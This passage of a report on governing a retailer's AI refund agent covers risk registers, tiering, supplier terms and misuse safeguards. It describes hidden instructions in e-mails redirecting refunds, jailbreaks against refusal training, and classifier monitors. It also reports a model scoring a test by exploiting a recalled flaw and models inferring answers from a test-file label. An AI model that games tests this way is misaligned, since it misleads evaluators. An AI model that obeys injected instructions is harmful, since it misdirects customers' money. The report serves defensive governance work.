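| Foreseeable misuse | False claims of a return; instructions hidden in e-mails; redirected refunds |
| People affected | Customers, including those whom a fraudster impersonates |
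| Tier | Each action rated separately; changes of bank details provisionally the highest |
| Last review | 1 October 2026, by the risk team; next review within six months, or at any change of model, tool or permission |

The row on permissions deserves the closest reading because it would prompt a reviewer to ask why software that reads strangers' emails can change a customer's bank account on its own. A reviewer would be unlikely to ask this if the entry read only "automates refunds". But the entry doesn't include the reason, and NAIC cautions that a register should not replace impact assessments and risk management.

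Fintech News Singapore reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines call on financial firms to identify their AI use and maintain accurate inventories. The requirements on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

### How agents multiply unseen

Agent sprawl is the growth of AI agents beyond an organisation's ability to list them, assign owners to them and retire them. It happens partly because people can now build an agent with little or no programming, though running and monitoring it responsibly is much harder, as IBM's *What is AI Agent Sprawl?* points out. An employee who builds an agent for her own team has no particular reason to tell anyone outside it.

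Other agents come built into purchased software. Most organisations also use several agent platforms, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), so no single supplier's dashboard is likely to list every agent. ASD's ACSC warns that agents can also start sub-agents, in chains of delegation that operators don't always see.

In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit organisation, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. Of these, 68% were highly confident in their visibility of their organisation's agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. These agents were most often found in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and language-model platforms (47%). Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and many agents keep their access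 after they are no longer needed.

Token Security, which sells tools for finding agents, funded the survey and helped write the questions. The press release's headline claim that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents overstates the results, because respondents were reporting agents they had already discovered. Still, the answers suggest that most of these organisations had gaps in their lists, and that confidence in a list is a poor guide to whether it is complete.

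Other estimates vary with the question asked. SAP reports that fewer than half of the organisations in its survey could see an inventory of their agents, while IBM reports that 18% had a current and complete one. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports that, in a survey of 750 enterprise leaders for the software company AvePoint, only 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. This last figure is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on leaders knowing what they have missed.

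Gartner predicts that the average Fortune 500 company will have more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025, as Express Computer's *Gartner flags rising AI agent sprawl, outlines six-step governance framework* reports. A ten-thousandfold increase in three years must depend heavily on what counts as an agent, so the exact number is a poor basis for planning. But even 1,500 agents would be too many for a register updated by hand.

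ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running to find any that are unregistered. They also advise denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't in the register. Denying access works better than asking staff to report their unregistered agents, because an unregistered agent stops working and its builder gets in touch.

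Blocking access won't catch an agent that never connects to the company's systems, such as one that an employee runs on a personal account with customer data she has pasted in. The retailer could look for such agents in expense claims, invoices from AI suppliers and network traffic. It should also make registration quick, because a slow process gives employees a reason to hide their agents.

### What to obtain from suppliers

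Several other companies may have contributed to the refund agent listed in the register. IMDA describes a chain that runs from the model developer to the platform provider, the tool providers, the system provider that assembles the agent, the deployer and the users. The retailer is both system provider and deployer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds the recipient, someone affected by the agent's action who had no part in it, such as a customer whose refund goes to a fraudster.

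In this chain, the company that knows about a risk may not be the one that can control it. The model developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how a retailer will use it. A company that adapts the model for retailers knows the sector but often has less technical skill than the developer. The retailer knows what it wants the agent to do but may know nothing about the faults others have found. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why this information doesn't reach the deployer: suppliers keep it confidential, they don't realise they have created a risk, or the risk appears only when the parts work together.

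A contract can recover some of that knowledge, and the retailer should plan for each request to fail:

| What to obtain | What the refund agent needs | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | A record of every tool call and every access to data, which the retailer can keep | Record the same calls in the retailer's own order and payment systems |
| Notice of model changes | A warning before the version changes, and time to test the new one | Repeat the tests on a fixed schedule and whenever refund patterns shift |
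| Incident notice | Prompt news of breaches and faults that could affect the agent | Keep a way to cut off the supplier's access immediately |
| Security features | Access keys limited to particular tasks, and a separate identity for each agent | Enforce limits in the payment system; keep bank details out of reach |

IMDA also suggests terms on performance guarantees and data protection, and wants suppliers to disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data. ASD's ACSC recommends a register of third-party components and refers buyers to guidance on the software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product. The retailer can use such a list to check whether a newly reported flaw affects its agent.

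Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist making promises about agents because the main risk, an unexpected action, is so hard to predict. Regulation can strengthen the buyer's bargaining position. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires financial firms to make sure their IT outsourcing suppliers disclose developments that could materially affect the service, cooperate with the regulator and allow access for audits. Suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial firms. A retailer has no such rule to rely on and will often have to accept the standard contract.

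If a supplier lacks the necessary security features, IMDA advises looking for an alternative, building the system in-house or narrowing the use. Narrowing is probably the cheapest option for the retailer. It could still use an agent from a supplier that won't provide logs to draft replies to customers, while an employee makes the payments. MSD applies a similar limit by default. It confines the agents inside purchased software to the supplier's own system, because suppliers may not have thoroughly tested their agents on other platforms.

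### Whether a human is always accountable

IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. Regulators have enforced this principle against organisations. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that the cause was a poorly understood model, not a human decision to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence, reasoning that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

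This establishes that the organisation must answer for the harm, but it's much less clear who inside the organisation should have prevented it. Suppose the refund agent's model supplier releases an update without notice, and the share of wrongful refunds rises from 1% to 2%. The warehouse check still stops three quarters of them, but the monthly loss doubles to 2,000 euros.

The retailer is losing twice as much money as it agreed to lose, although each party can give a reasonable account of what it did. The supplier didn't know that anyone used its model to pay refunds. The product team tested the earlier version properly. The risk team reviewed the warehouse check, which still works as designed, and the owner relied on both teams.

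The cause of an error is even harder to trace when several agents work together. ASD's ACSC describes a payment error that results from a chain of decisions by planning, retrieval and execution agents. Each agent has a limited task, and the logs are fragmented.

The legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, whom Reed and colleagues cite, argue that accountability is coherent only when the responsible party knows about a risk and can control it. A deployer often can do neither, yet it is the party regulators can reach. Careful monitoring can even count against a deployer, because its records prove it knew about a problem, while a firm with poor records can plead ignorance.

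Responsibility can also be unclear when no AI agents are involved. The UK regulator Ofcom reviewed online platforms' first year of safety risk assessments and found that many platforms had not clearly identified who was responsible for the process.

Reed and colleagues would keep the deployer primarily responsible but also hold suppliers accountable according to their contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Regulators could do this indirectly, by issuing guidance on what deployers should ask for, or directly, by regulating suppliers. Direct regulation could subject suppliers to overlapping and contradictory national rules, and foreign governments may object. Microsoft helped to fund the research, but the proposal would put more duties on companies like Microsoft, so there is less reason than usual to suspect that its interests shaped the proposal.

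They also suggest judging an agent by whether it performs at least as well as a human would in the same situation. This test is workable for refunds, since the retailer can compare the agent with its clerks. But an average can hide the fact that a faulty agent can repeat the same mistake in thousands of refunds before anyone looks, whereas a careless clerk makes mistakes one at a time and a colleague may notice.

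Other remedies make decisions easier to trace. ASD's ACSC and its partners would allow agents to delegate tasks without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of authority. IMDA would tie each agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Tying it to a supervising agent helps with tracing, but the chain has to continue until it reaches a human.

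The most useful remedy for the retailer, and a cheap one, is to give the head of customer service the running total of wrongful refunds and let her suspend payments when it passes 1,000 euros in a month. She can then stop the loss before anyone has worked out who caused it, and the retailer can raise the unannounced update with its supplier afterwards.

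## Rating each use by its risk

In the refund agent's register entry, changes of bank details are provisionally in the top tier, and the agent's other actions have no tier yet. To complete the entry, the retailer has to judge the impact and likelihood of a failure for each action, use those judgements to assign a tier, and attach controls to that tier. The published methods use much the same questions but combine the answers differently, so the choice of method can change an action's tier.

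### From a list of actions to a tier

The retailer starts by listing what the refund agent can do, because a single rating for "customer service" would cover both harmless and dangerous actions. The agent looks up orders and returns, sends replies, pays refunds and changes bank details.

The retailer then judges how bad a failure of each action would be. IMDA asks how much error the use can tolerate. A poor summary of an internal meeting is a nuisance, whereas a wrong payment costs somebody money. Access to sensitive data raises the impact, especially if the agent's memory keeps that data between sessions. The ability to change data as well as read it also raises the impact. Finally, the retailer considers whether the action can be undone. An agent can easily move a meeting it scheduled at the wrong time, but nobody can recall an e-mail to a customer.

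Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy and the complexity of the task. Picking out action points from a transcript is easier than applying a nuanced policy on data sharing. An agent that reads only documents maintained by trusted colleagues gives attackers fewer opportunities than one that reads the web or, like the refund agent, strangers' e-mails. If a supplier provides or runs the agent, the deployer may not be able to see how it works, which is another reason to rate the likelihood higher.

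Rating actions one at a time can miss the connections between them. Reading an e-mail does no damage, but it is how a fraudster's instruction reaches the payment tool. IMDA therefore recommends taint tracing, which means mapping the routes that untrusted data can take through the system. One route runs from the customer's e-mail to the tool that changes bank details, so whoever rates that tool has to consider everyone who can e-mail the retailer.

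With three tiers, the retailer's ratings might look like this:

| Action | Impact of a failure | Likelihood | Tier | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order or return | Low: changes nothing, though it can expose personal data | Low: a fixed query | Low | Read-only access; logs |
| Send a reply | Moderate: may promise something false | Moderate: the model writes freely | Middle | Standard wording on refund policy; checks on a sample |
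| Pay a refund | Moderate: 40 euros on average | Moderate: e-mails may contain lies or hidden instructions | Middle | Warehouse check; caps on each refund and on the monthly total |
| Change bank details | High: redirects a customer's money, perhaps for good | Moderate: the same e-mails, and fraudsters have a strong motive | High | An employee approves each change, or the agent loses the tool |

Other software has to enforce each tier's limits, and a named manager then accepts or refuses the residual risk.

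### Why the rarer action needs the stricter tier

If the retailer can estimate the numbers for an action, it can check its tiers against the expected loss, which is the number of actions multiplied by the error rate and the cost of an error. The earlier figure of one wrongful refund in a hundred included refunds claimed by dishonest customers. Suppose the agent's own error rate before controls is 0.5% for both refunds and bank details.

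| Action | Actions a month | Errors at 0.5% | Cost per error | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund | 10,000 | 50 | 40 euros | 2,000 euros |
| Change bank details | 200 | 1 | 5,000 euros | 5,000 euros |

The 5,000 euros is far more than one refund because it includes later payments to the wrong account, compensation and the cost of an investigation. In total, wrong bank details cost two and a half times as much as wrong refunds, and their error rate would have to fall to 0.2% before the two losses were equal. A team that only counted mistakes would probably work on the refunds, because there are fifty wrong refunds for every wrong bank account.

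Suppose an employee checks every change of bank details and catches nine errors in ten. The expected loss falls to 500 euros a month, which is less than the 1,000 euros the manager already accepts on refunds. The manager might still refuse this use, because about once every ten months a customer's money would go to the wrong account, and a customer's euro has the same weight as the retailer's in the expected loss.

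### Four ways to combine the judgements

IMDA lists factors but gives no scores, weights or formula, so the organisation has to weigh them itself. This suits unusual cases, but two careful teams can put the same agent in different tiers, and the framework gives no way to decide between them.

GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability framework is more structured and starts from capabilities, meaning kinds of action such as running code, searching the internet or making business transactions. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) explain in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* that individual tools are a poor starting point because many tools do the same thing, and one tool can allow many different actions. According to GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, some baseline risks apply to every agent, and each capability adds its own. For business transactions, the added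 risks are unauthorised payments and leaks of the credentials used for the transactions.

The team rates each applicable risk from 1 to 5 for impact and from 1 to 5 for likelihood. The organisation sets a minimum for each rating rather than multiplying the two, and a risk needs explicit controls only if it reaches both minimums. The framework divides controls into three levels: those every system must have, those a team should adopt or adapt, and extra ones for high-risk systems.

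Khoo and colleagues assess two hypothetical agents. The first researches topics on the web, and 38 risks apply to it. Ten of them meet the minimum scores of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and these require 17 controls. The second agent writes simple web apps and releases them for testing. It has more capabilities, so 48 risks apply. The company in this example is more cautious and sets both minimums at 3, which leaves 25 risks.

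Setting separate minimums for impact and likelihood can discard the kind of risk that worries the retailer. If the retailer rated a fraudulent change of bank details 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood, the minimums in the research example would remove it from the list. It would be sensible to keep every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems. The framework has not yet been evaluated empirically, as its authors acknowledge.

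Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, reduce the judgements to one number. A language model, with human review where needed, scores an action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as privacy, consent and reversibility. It scores each dimension *d* in every context *c* that applies, for example an untrusted website. The total, called gamma, is a weighted sum:

γ = Σ u(d) × [ Σ p(c|d) × s(c,d) ]

Here s(c,d) is the score, p(c|d) is the weight of the context within its dimension, and u(d) is the weight of the dimension. The context weights for each dimension add up to 1. Dividing by the total weight of the dimensions puts every action on the same scale:

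normalised γ = 100 × γ ÷ Σ u(d)

Under the sample thresholds, the system automatically approves an action that scores below 30, applies safeguards between 30 and 60, and refers it to a person above 60. The one worked case is a web agent about to submit a sign-up form with personal data. This action scores 0.80 on consent, 0.72 on autonomy and 0.55 on reversibility, and 0.58 overall, or 58 out of 100. The agent therefore confirms which e-mail address to use and verifies the user before it submits the form.

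An average can hide a severe risk behind several mild ones. Suppose changing bank details scores 0.9 on financial harm, 0.9 on reversibility, 0.3 on privacy, and 0.1 each on fairness and transparency, all weighted equally. The overall score is 46, so under the sample thresholds the change doesn't have to go to a person.

Satta Chiris and Mishra partly guard against this with a second number, the variance, which measures how far the individual scores lie from the average. They convert it into a concentration score by multiplying its square root by 200, which gives 73 out of 100 for the bank details. A high concentration score means that a few individual scores account for most of the risk and that someone should look at those. A retailer using AURA would have to act on both numbers. Their paper describes benefits for the sign-up agent but reports no experiment comparing the scores with actual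 harm.

The TrustX method takes the opposite approach to severe scores. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, authority to act, reversibility and data sensitivity. (GovTech's framework also goes by the acronym ARC, but the two are separate.) The tier follows from these rules:

- Tier 3, high risk: any dimension scores 3, or the agent works with full autonomy while people only observe.
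- Tier 2, medium risk: the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- Tier 1, low risk: every dimension scores 1.

One of their examples, a decision-support system, averages only 1.42 but goes into Tier 3 because it handles regulated data. The average in the rules is redundant because no agent can average 1.5 without scoring at least 2 somewhere. Tier 1 involves basic controls such as documentation and audit logs, Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch, and Tier 3 calls for outside validation and perhaps board approval.

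This cautious method puts four of Liu and colleagues' seven example agent types in Tier 3 and none in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types is in Tier 2, because it keeps a memory of the session and has access to internal code. When most agents are in the top tier, reviewers can't use the tiers to decide where to look first. The method also rates the agent as a whole, so the refund agent's order lookups would be in the same tier as its changes to bank details.

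The refund agent's score is open to dispute. Full authority to execute transactions scores 3 under the rubric, yet the example transaction agent scores 1 on that dimension and is placed in Tier 2. Perhaps Liu and colleagues meant a more limited agent, but a retailer that copied their example would place its agent a tier lower than one that applied the rubric. They call their scores illustrative and name subjective scoring as a main limitation.

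| Method | What the team rates | How it reaches a result | Reported validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | A use, by factors of impact and likelihood | Judgement, without scores | Company cases; few outcome figures |
| GovTech | Each risk that comes with the agent's design and capabilities | Separate minimums for impact and likelihood | Two hypothetical examples |
| AURA | Each action, by dimension and context | Weighted average from 0 to 100, plus variance | One sample case |
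| TrustX | The whole agent, on twelve dimensions | The highest score sets the tier | Illustrative scores for seven types |

None of these methods has been shown to give higher ratings to agents that go on to cause more harm, so the choice between them has to rest on how each one fails. For the refund agent, GovTech's list of capabilities is good for finding risks, and TrustX's rule that one severe score is enough for a high rating is good for rating them, provided the retailer applies the rule to each action separately.

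### Tiers at Dayos and MSD

Dayos, the automation company, rates tasks much as the retailer rates actions. It replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent in 45 days and cut annual licence costs by 121,000 dollars. According to IMDA, Dayos scored every type of ticket before the launch on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

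| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a solution and carry it out once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
| 2 | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production releases, security changes, changes of permissions | Nothing |

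Dayos's rule of keeping the agent away from a tenth of the tickets is simple and still lets the company automate most of the work. But some access requests could arguably belong in either Tier 1 or Tier 3, because granting one can amount to changing somebody's permissions. Dayos's questions also leave out how likely a mistake is. That is reasonable for tickets where any error is easy to reverse, but it gives the company little help in deciding which moderate risks to work on first. The shares reflect Dayos's own mix of IT tickets, so another company has no reason to aim for 60% automation.

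According to IMDA, monitoring alone isn't enough for agents at the highest levels of agency at MSD, the pharmaceutical company with five such levels. Before it allows those levels, MSD wants a layer in place that enforces policy while agents run. It is building this layer at its AI gateway, which agents' requests pass through.

The retailer could also copy MSD's rule that keeps suppliers' agents inside their own software. For instance, an agent built into the retailer's customer database might summarise complaints there but have no access to the payment system.

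### Multiplying scores and guessing probabilities

Many organisations rate impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Some newer methods for AI also multiply ratings, such as the Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment that the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) released in November 2025. It multiplies criticality, autonomy, permission and impact.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that such scores usually show only an order, like places in a race. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no definite meaning.

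Suppose the retailer rates two of its refund agent's risks, giving wrong refunds an impact of 2 and a likelihood of 4, and wrong bank details an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 2. Both products are 8, although the expected losses are 2,000 and 5,000 euros. Relabelling the five impact levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 keeps their order but changes the products to 8 and 16, so which risk looks worse depends on the choice of labels.

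Risk scores can even rank the smaller of two risks higher. Krisper describes two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. The standard rates the first as medium risk and the second as high, but the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

Krisper recommends estimating real quantities as ranges and simulating many combinations of them to estimate the likelihood of each size of loss. If the retailer thinks the error rate for bank details is between 0.1% and 1.5%, and the cost of an error is between 1,000 and 20,000 euros, the expected monthly loss could be anything from 200 to 60,000 euros. A range that wide, which the single figure of 5,000 euros does not show, is a good reason not to let the agent make these changes alone. The ranges are still guesses, though,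 and Krisper concedes that quantitative methods can also miss a risk that nobody thought of.

The retailer can correct a guess about an error rate quickly for common actions but only slowly for rare ones. After a month with 50 errors in 10,000 refunds, it knows the error rate fairly well. With 200 changes of bank details a month and a true error rate of 0.5%, about 37% of months would have no errors, while about 8% would have three or more, costing at least 15,000 euros. A month without errors is also compatible with a true rate as high as 1.5%, so lowering the tier after one such month, or even two, would be a mistake.

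### Who does the rating, and when it expires

Ratings also vary with the rater. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) compares how AI models and people rate the risk of the same work activities. The people tended to give higher ratings than the models, and those in risk and management roles gave higher ratings than technologists. If the product team rates its own agent, the retailer can expect a lower risk tier than its risk team would give.

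Language models are not a neutral substitute for human judgement. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), the majority view of five models on agents' behaviour matched human labels in 76.5% of 226 cases. Where all five models agreed, the match rose to 97.7%, so disagreement between models is a useful sign that a person should look at the case. *AURA-Eval* does not test Satta Chiris and Mishra's scoring method.

A better safeguard is to have two people rate each use independently and compare their answers. *The CASE Framework* (2026), which scores how well an organisation controls its agents, has two assessors work from fixed descriptions of each score and count only measures for which they have evidence. The retailer could write similar descriptions for its tiers, such as "high: an error can send a customer's money to someone else". It should also keep each person's ratings. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating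 Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) recommends measuring agreement between raters but could not report it for its own panel because the individual scores no longer existed.

Even a rating that everyone agrees on applies only to the agent as it was when assessed. If the product team later gives the refund agent a tool for issuing store credit, which its register entry prohibits, the old tiers no longer cover everything the agent can do. Liu and colleagues advise repeating the assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change.

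Automated scoring can make this problem harder to notice. To save time, AURA stores past scores and reuses them when the same action recurs. If the stored description of "send a reply" doesn't mention that a reply can now include a credit voucher, the system may keep approving the action based on a score from before the voucher existed.

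## Preventing deliberate misuse

A fraudster can still attempt to change bank details even when such changes are in the top tier. Who can stop misuse depends on where it takes place. The model's developer can see what each account holder asks for, but all of the retailer's traffic reaches the developer through one account. Only the retailer can tell which customer or employee sent a message and whether the sender's claims are true.

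### Customers, employees and outsiders

A customer might misuse a retailer's AI agent by claiming a refund for shoes she has kept, or by getting it to write her homework. The developer can do almost nothing about the false claim, because it reads like an honest one and only the retailer knows whether the shoes were returned. The developer can help prevent the homework request from succeeding by training the model to stay in its assigned role, but the retailer has to define that role. The retailer can also limit how many messages each customer sends.

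An employee might use the agent to look up an ex-partner's address, or change its instructions so that it pays a friend. Both look like authorised use by the retailer to the developer. The retailer can restrict who searches customer records, compare each clerk's searches with that clerk's assigned cases, and require a second person to approve any change to the agent's instructions.

Developers' own staff could also misuse models, and they may have access to versions with fewer restrictions than the public ones. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers adopt controls strong enough to stop even their chief executive from getting round the company's usage policy.

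An outsider may use a general model for fraud, cyberattacks, disinformation or weapons without using the retailer's systems. Only the developer, or a company that hosts the model, can refuse the request or close the account. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy and remove the safeguards, and neither measure can prevent misuse of that copy. The retailer sees only the result, such as a convincing fake photograph of damage to intact shoes.

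### Capability thresholds and the safeguards they trigger

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks for the most severe kinds of misuse. A framework defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model could help someone cause severe harm. The developer tests whether a new model has reached the threshold and, if so, must apply stronger safeguards. These frameworks mostly exclude everyday misuse. Anthropic, for example, limits its framework to catastrophic risks and leaves others, such as fraudulent refunds, to its usage policy and other work.

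Four of the thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI concern misuse:

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | How the developer decides | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training | Analysis and argument, without a fixed test | Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for finding weaknesses, security for the weights |
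| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace scarce experts in a well-funded team | The same | Protections at least as strong, across more uses; advice to policymakers on early detection |
| OpenAI, High in biology | Help a novice who pursues a known pathogen | Benchmarks, with experts' scores for comparison | Refusals, blocks and bans |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems | Benchmarks and expert-led attacks on hardened targets | Stricter refusals, more monitoring, restricted access, security during development |

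Anthropic used to specify the controls for each future level in advance but found this too rigid. It now recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. This lets the evidence change as models do, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument. It would prefer outside bodies to judge.

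GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how a threshold works in practice. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

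One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra got full marks, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different flaw from its training and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

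The biology tests are harder to interpret. Astra scored 48.4% on questions about what went wrong in laboratory procedures, above the 80th percentile of human experts (36.4%). It fell short on all four current tests for the Critical level in biology, but OpenAI describes the pass marks as preliminary, and three of them are based partly on a survey of 14 experts. OpenAI also retired an older test after finding that some versions of the model could infer the number of correct answers from a label in the test's files.

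OpenAI's own staff and leaders decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation to leadership. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and released the model two days after announcing that it was Critical.

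OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). By November, the company had added a safety review at each stage from training to release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

A threshold constrains a developer more if the developer has promised to stop when it can't provide the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, ended that commitment.

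According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic did not weaken any of its existing protections. But some stronger protections planned for future models, including RAND Security Level 4, a demanding security standard, became recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's main reason is competition. The total risk from AI depends on every developer, so if one paused while the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that paused could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

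Critics object more to the broken promise than to this reasoning. One reader commented on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for this.

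The critics have the stronger case on trust. When Anthropic wrote the first policy in 2023, it could foresee that competitors might not pause, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage. The competitive argument may still be correct, but a company that buys a model should treat its developer's framework as a description of current plans, which the developer can change.

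Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, keeps two commitments to delay development and deployment if necessary. The first applies when Anthropic has a clear lead, and lasts until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The second applies when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Both cover only "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research, so a model that crossed only the weapons thresholds would trigger neither. Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies.

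The policy has stated since April that Anthropic may pause even when no commitment requires it. In November it did so, stopping the general release of new frontier models and postponing the early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing AI development but still rejects stopping it altogether as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will accept some commercial cost for safety even when it hasn't pledged to. But Anthropic chose the length of the training delay and wasn't responding to a particular danger, so the episode is weak evidence of what it would do if a safeguard failed and nobody knew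 how long the repair would take.

### Usage policies, refusals and classifiers

Protection against misuse today comes from several imperfect layers. The first is a usage policy, which lists what people may not do with the model. It deters only those who are willing to comply, but it gives the developer grounds for closing accounts. A vague policy can also deter legitimate users, such as a toxicologist who isn't sure whether her question is allowed. A retailer that deploys the model also needs its own rules for customers and staff.

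Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Attackers respond with jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round this training. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

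Stricter training also affects people with harmless questions. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra handled 99.8% of severe requests safely, up from 94.3% for the earlier model, but it also wrongly refused 2.2% of benign requests, up from 1.1%. A biology student would rarely notice the difference, but across millions of questions it adds up to many unhelpful answers.

Classifiers are separate models that check what goes into the main model and what comes out. OpenAI's misuse monitor scans every conversation in two steps. A fast classifier checks whether the conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then assesses whether a response is dangerous enough to block. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the main model's internal activity as the main model generates a response. If that activity looks suspicious, the system pauses the response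 until a second check clears it.

Classifiers can slow down or stop legitimate work. OpenAI warns that its safeguards for Astra may interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, particularly when an agent runs for a long time. Monitoring also takes computing power. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring, which covers more than misuse, at about 20%.

Developers also attack their own safeguards to find weaknesses before others do. One measured part of OpenAI's automated testing used about 200,000 GPU hours. The tests found new jailbreaks that got a model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

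Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and it set a goal of building an internal method at least as good as all of those participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company declared the goal complete in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with five months of outsiders' results on its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic assessed its own success, and a system that outperforms the paid participants could still miss jailbreaks that a government's specialists would find.

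### Ten malicious conversations in a million

Even an excellent classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose 10 conversations in a million are malicious, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 malicious conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred will be real.

The harm from false alerts depends on how the developer responds to them. If it only blocks the flagged responses, about 1,000 innocent people lose an answer and can rephrase the question. If it closes every flagged account, it shuts out about 111 innocent people for each malicious one, assuming one conversation per account. For half of the alerts to be correct at the same catch rate, the classifier could flag only 9 harmless conversations in a million.

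A second check is a more practical solution. Suppose a slower model reviews the alerts, confirms 90% of the malicious conversations and clears 99% of the harmless ones. About 8 malicious and 10 harmless conversations remain, few enough for a person to read. But the system now misses 2 malicious conversations instead of 1. The calculation also assumes the two checks make different mistakes, but a disguise that fools the first model may well fool the second.

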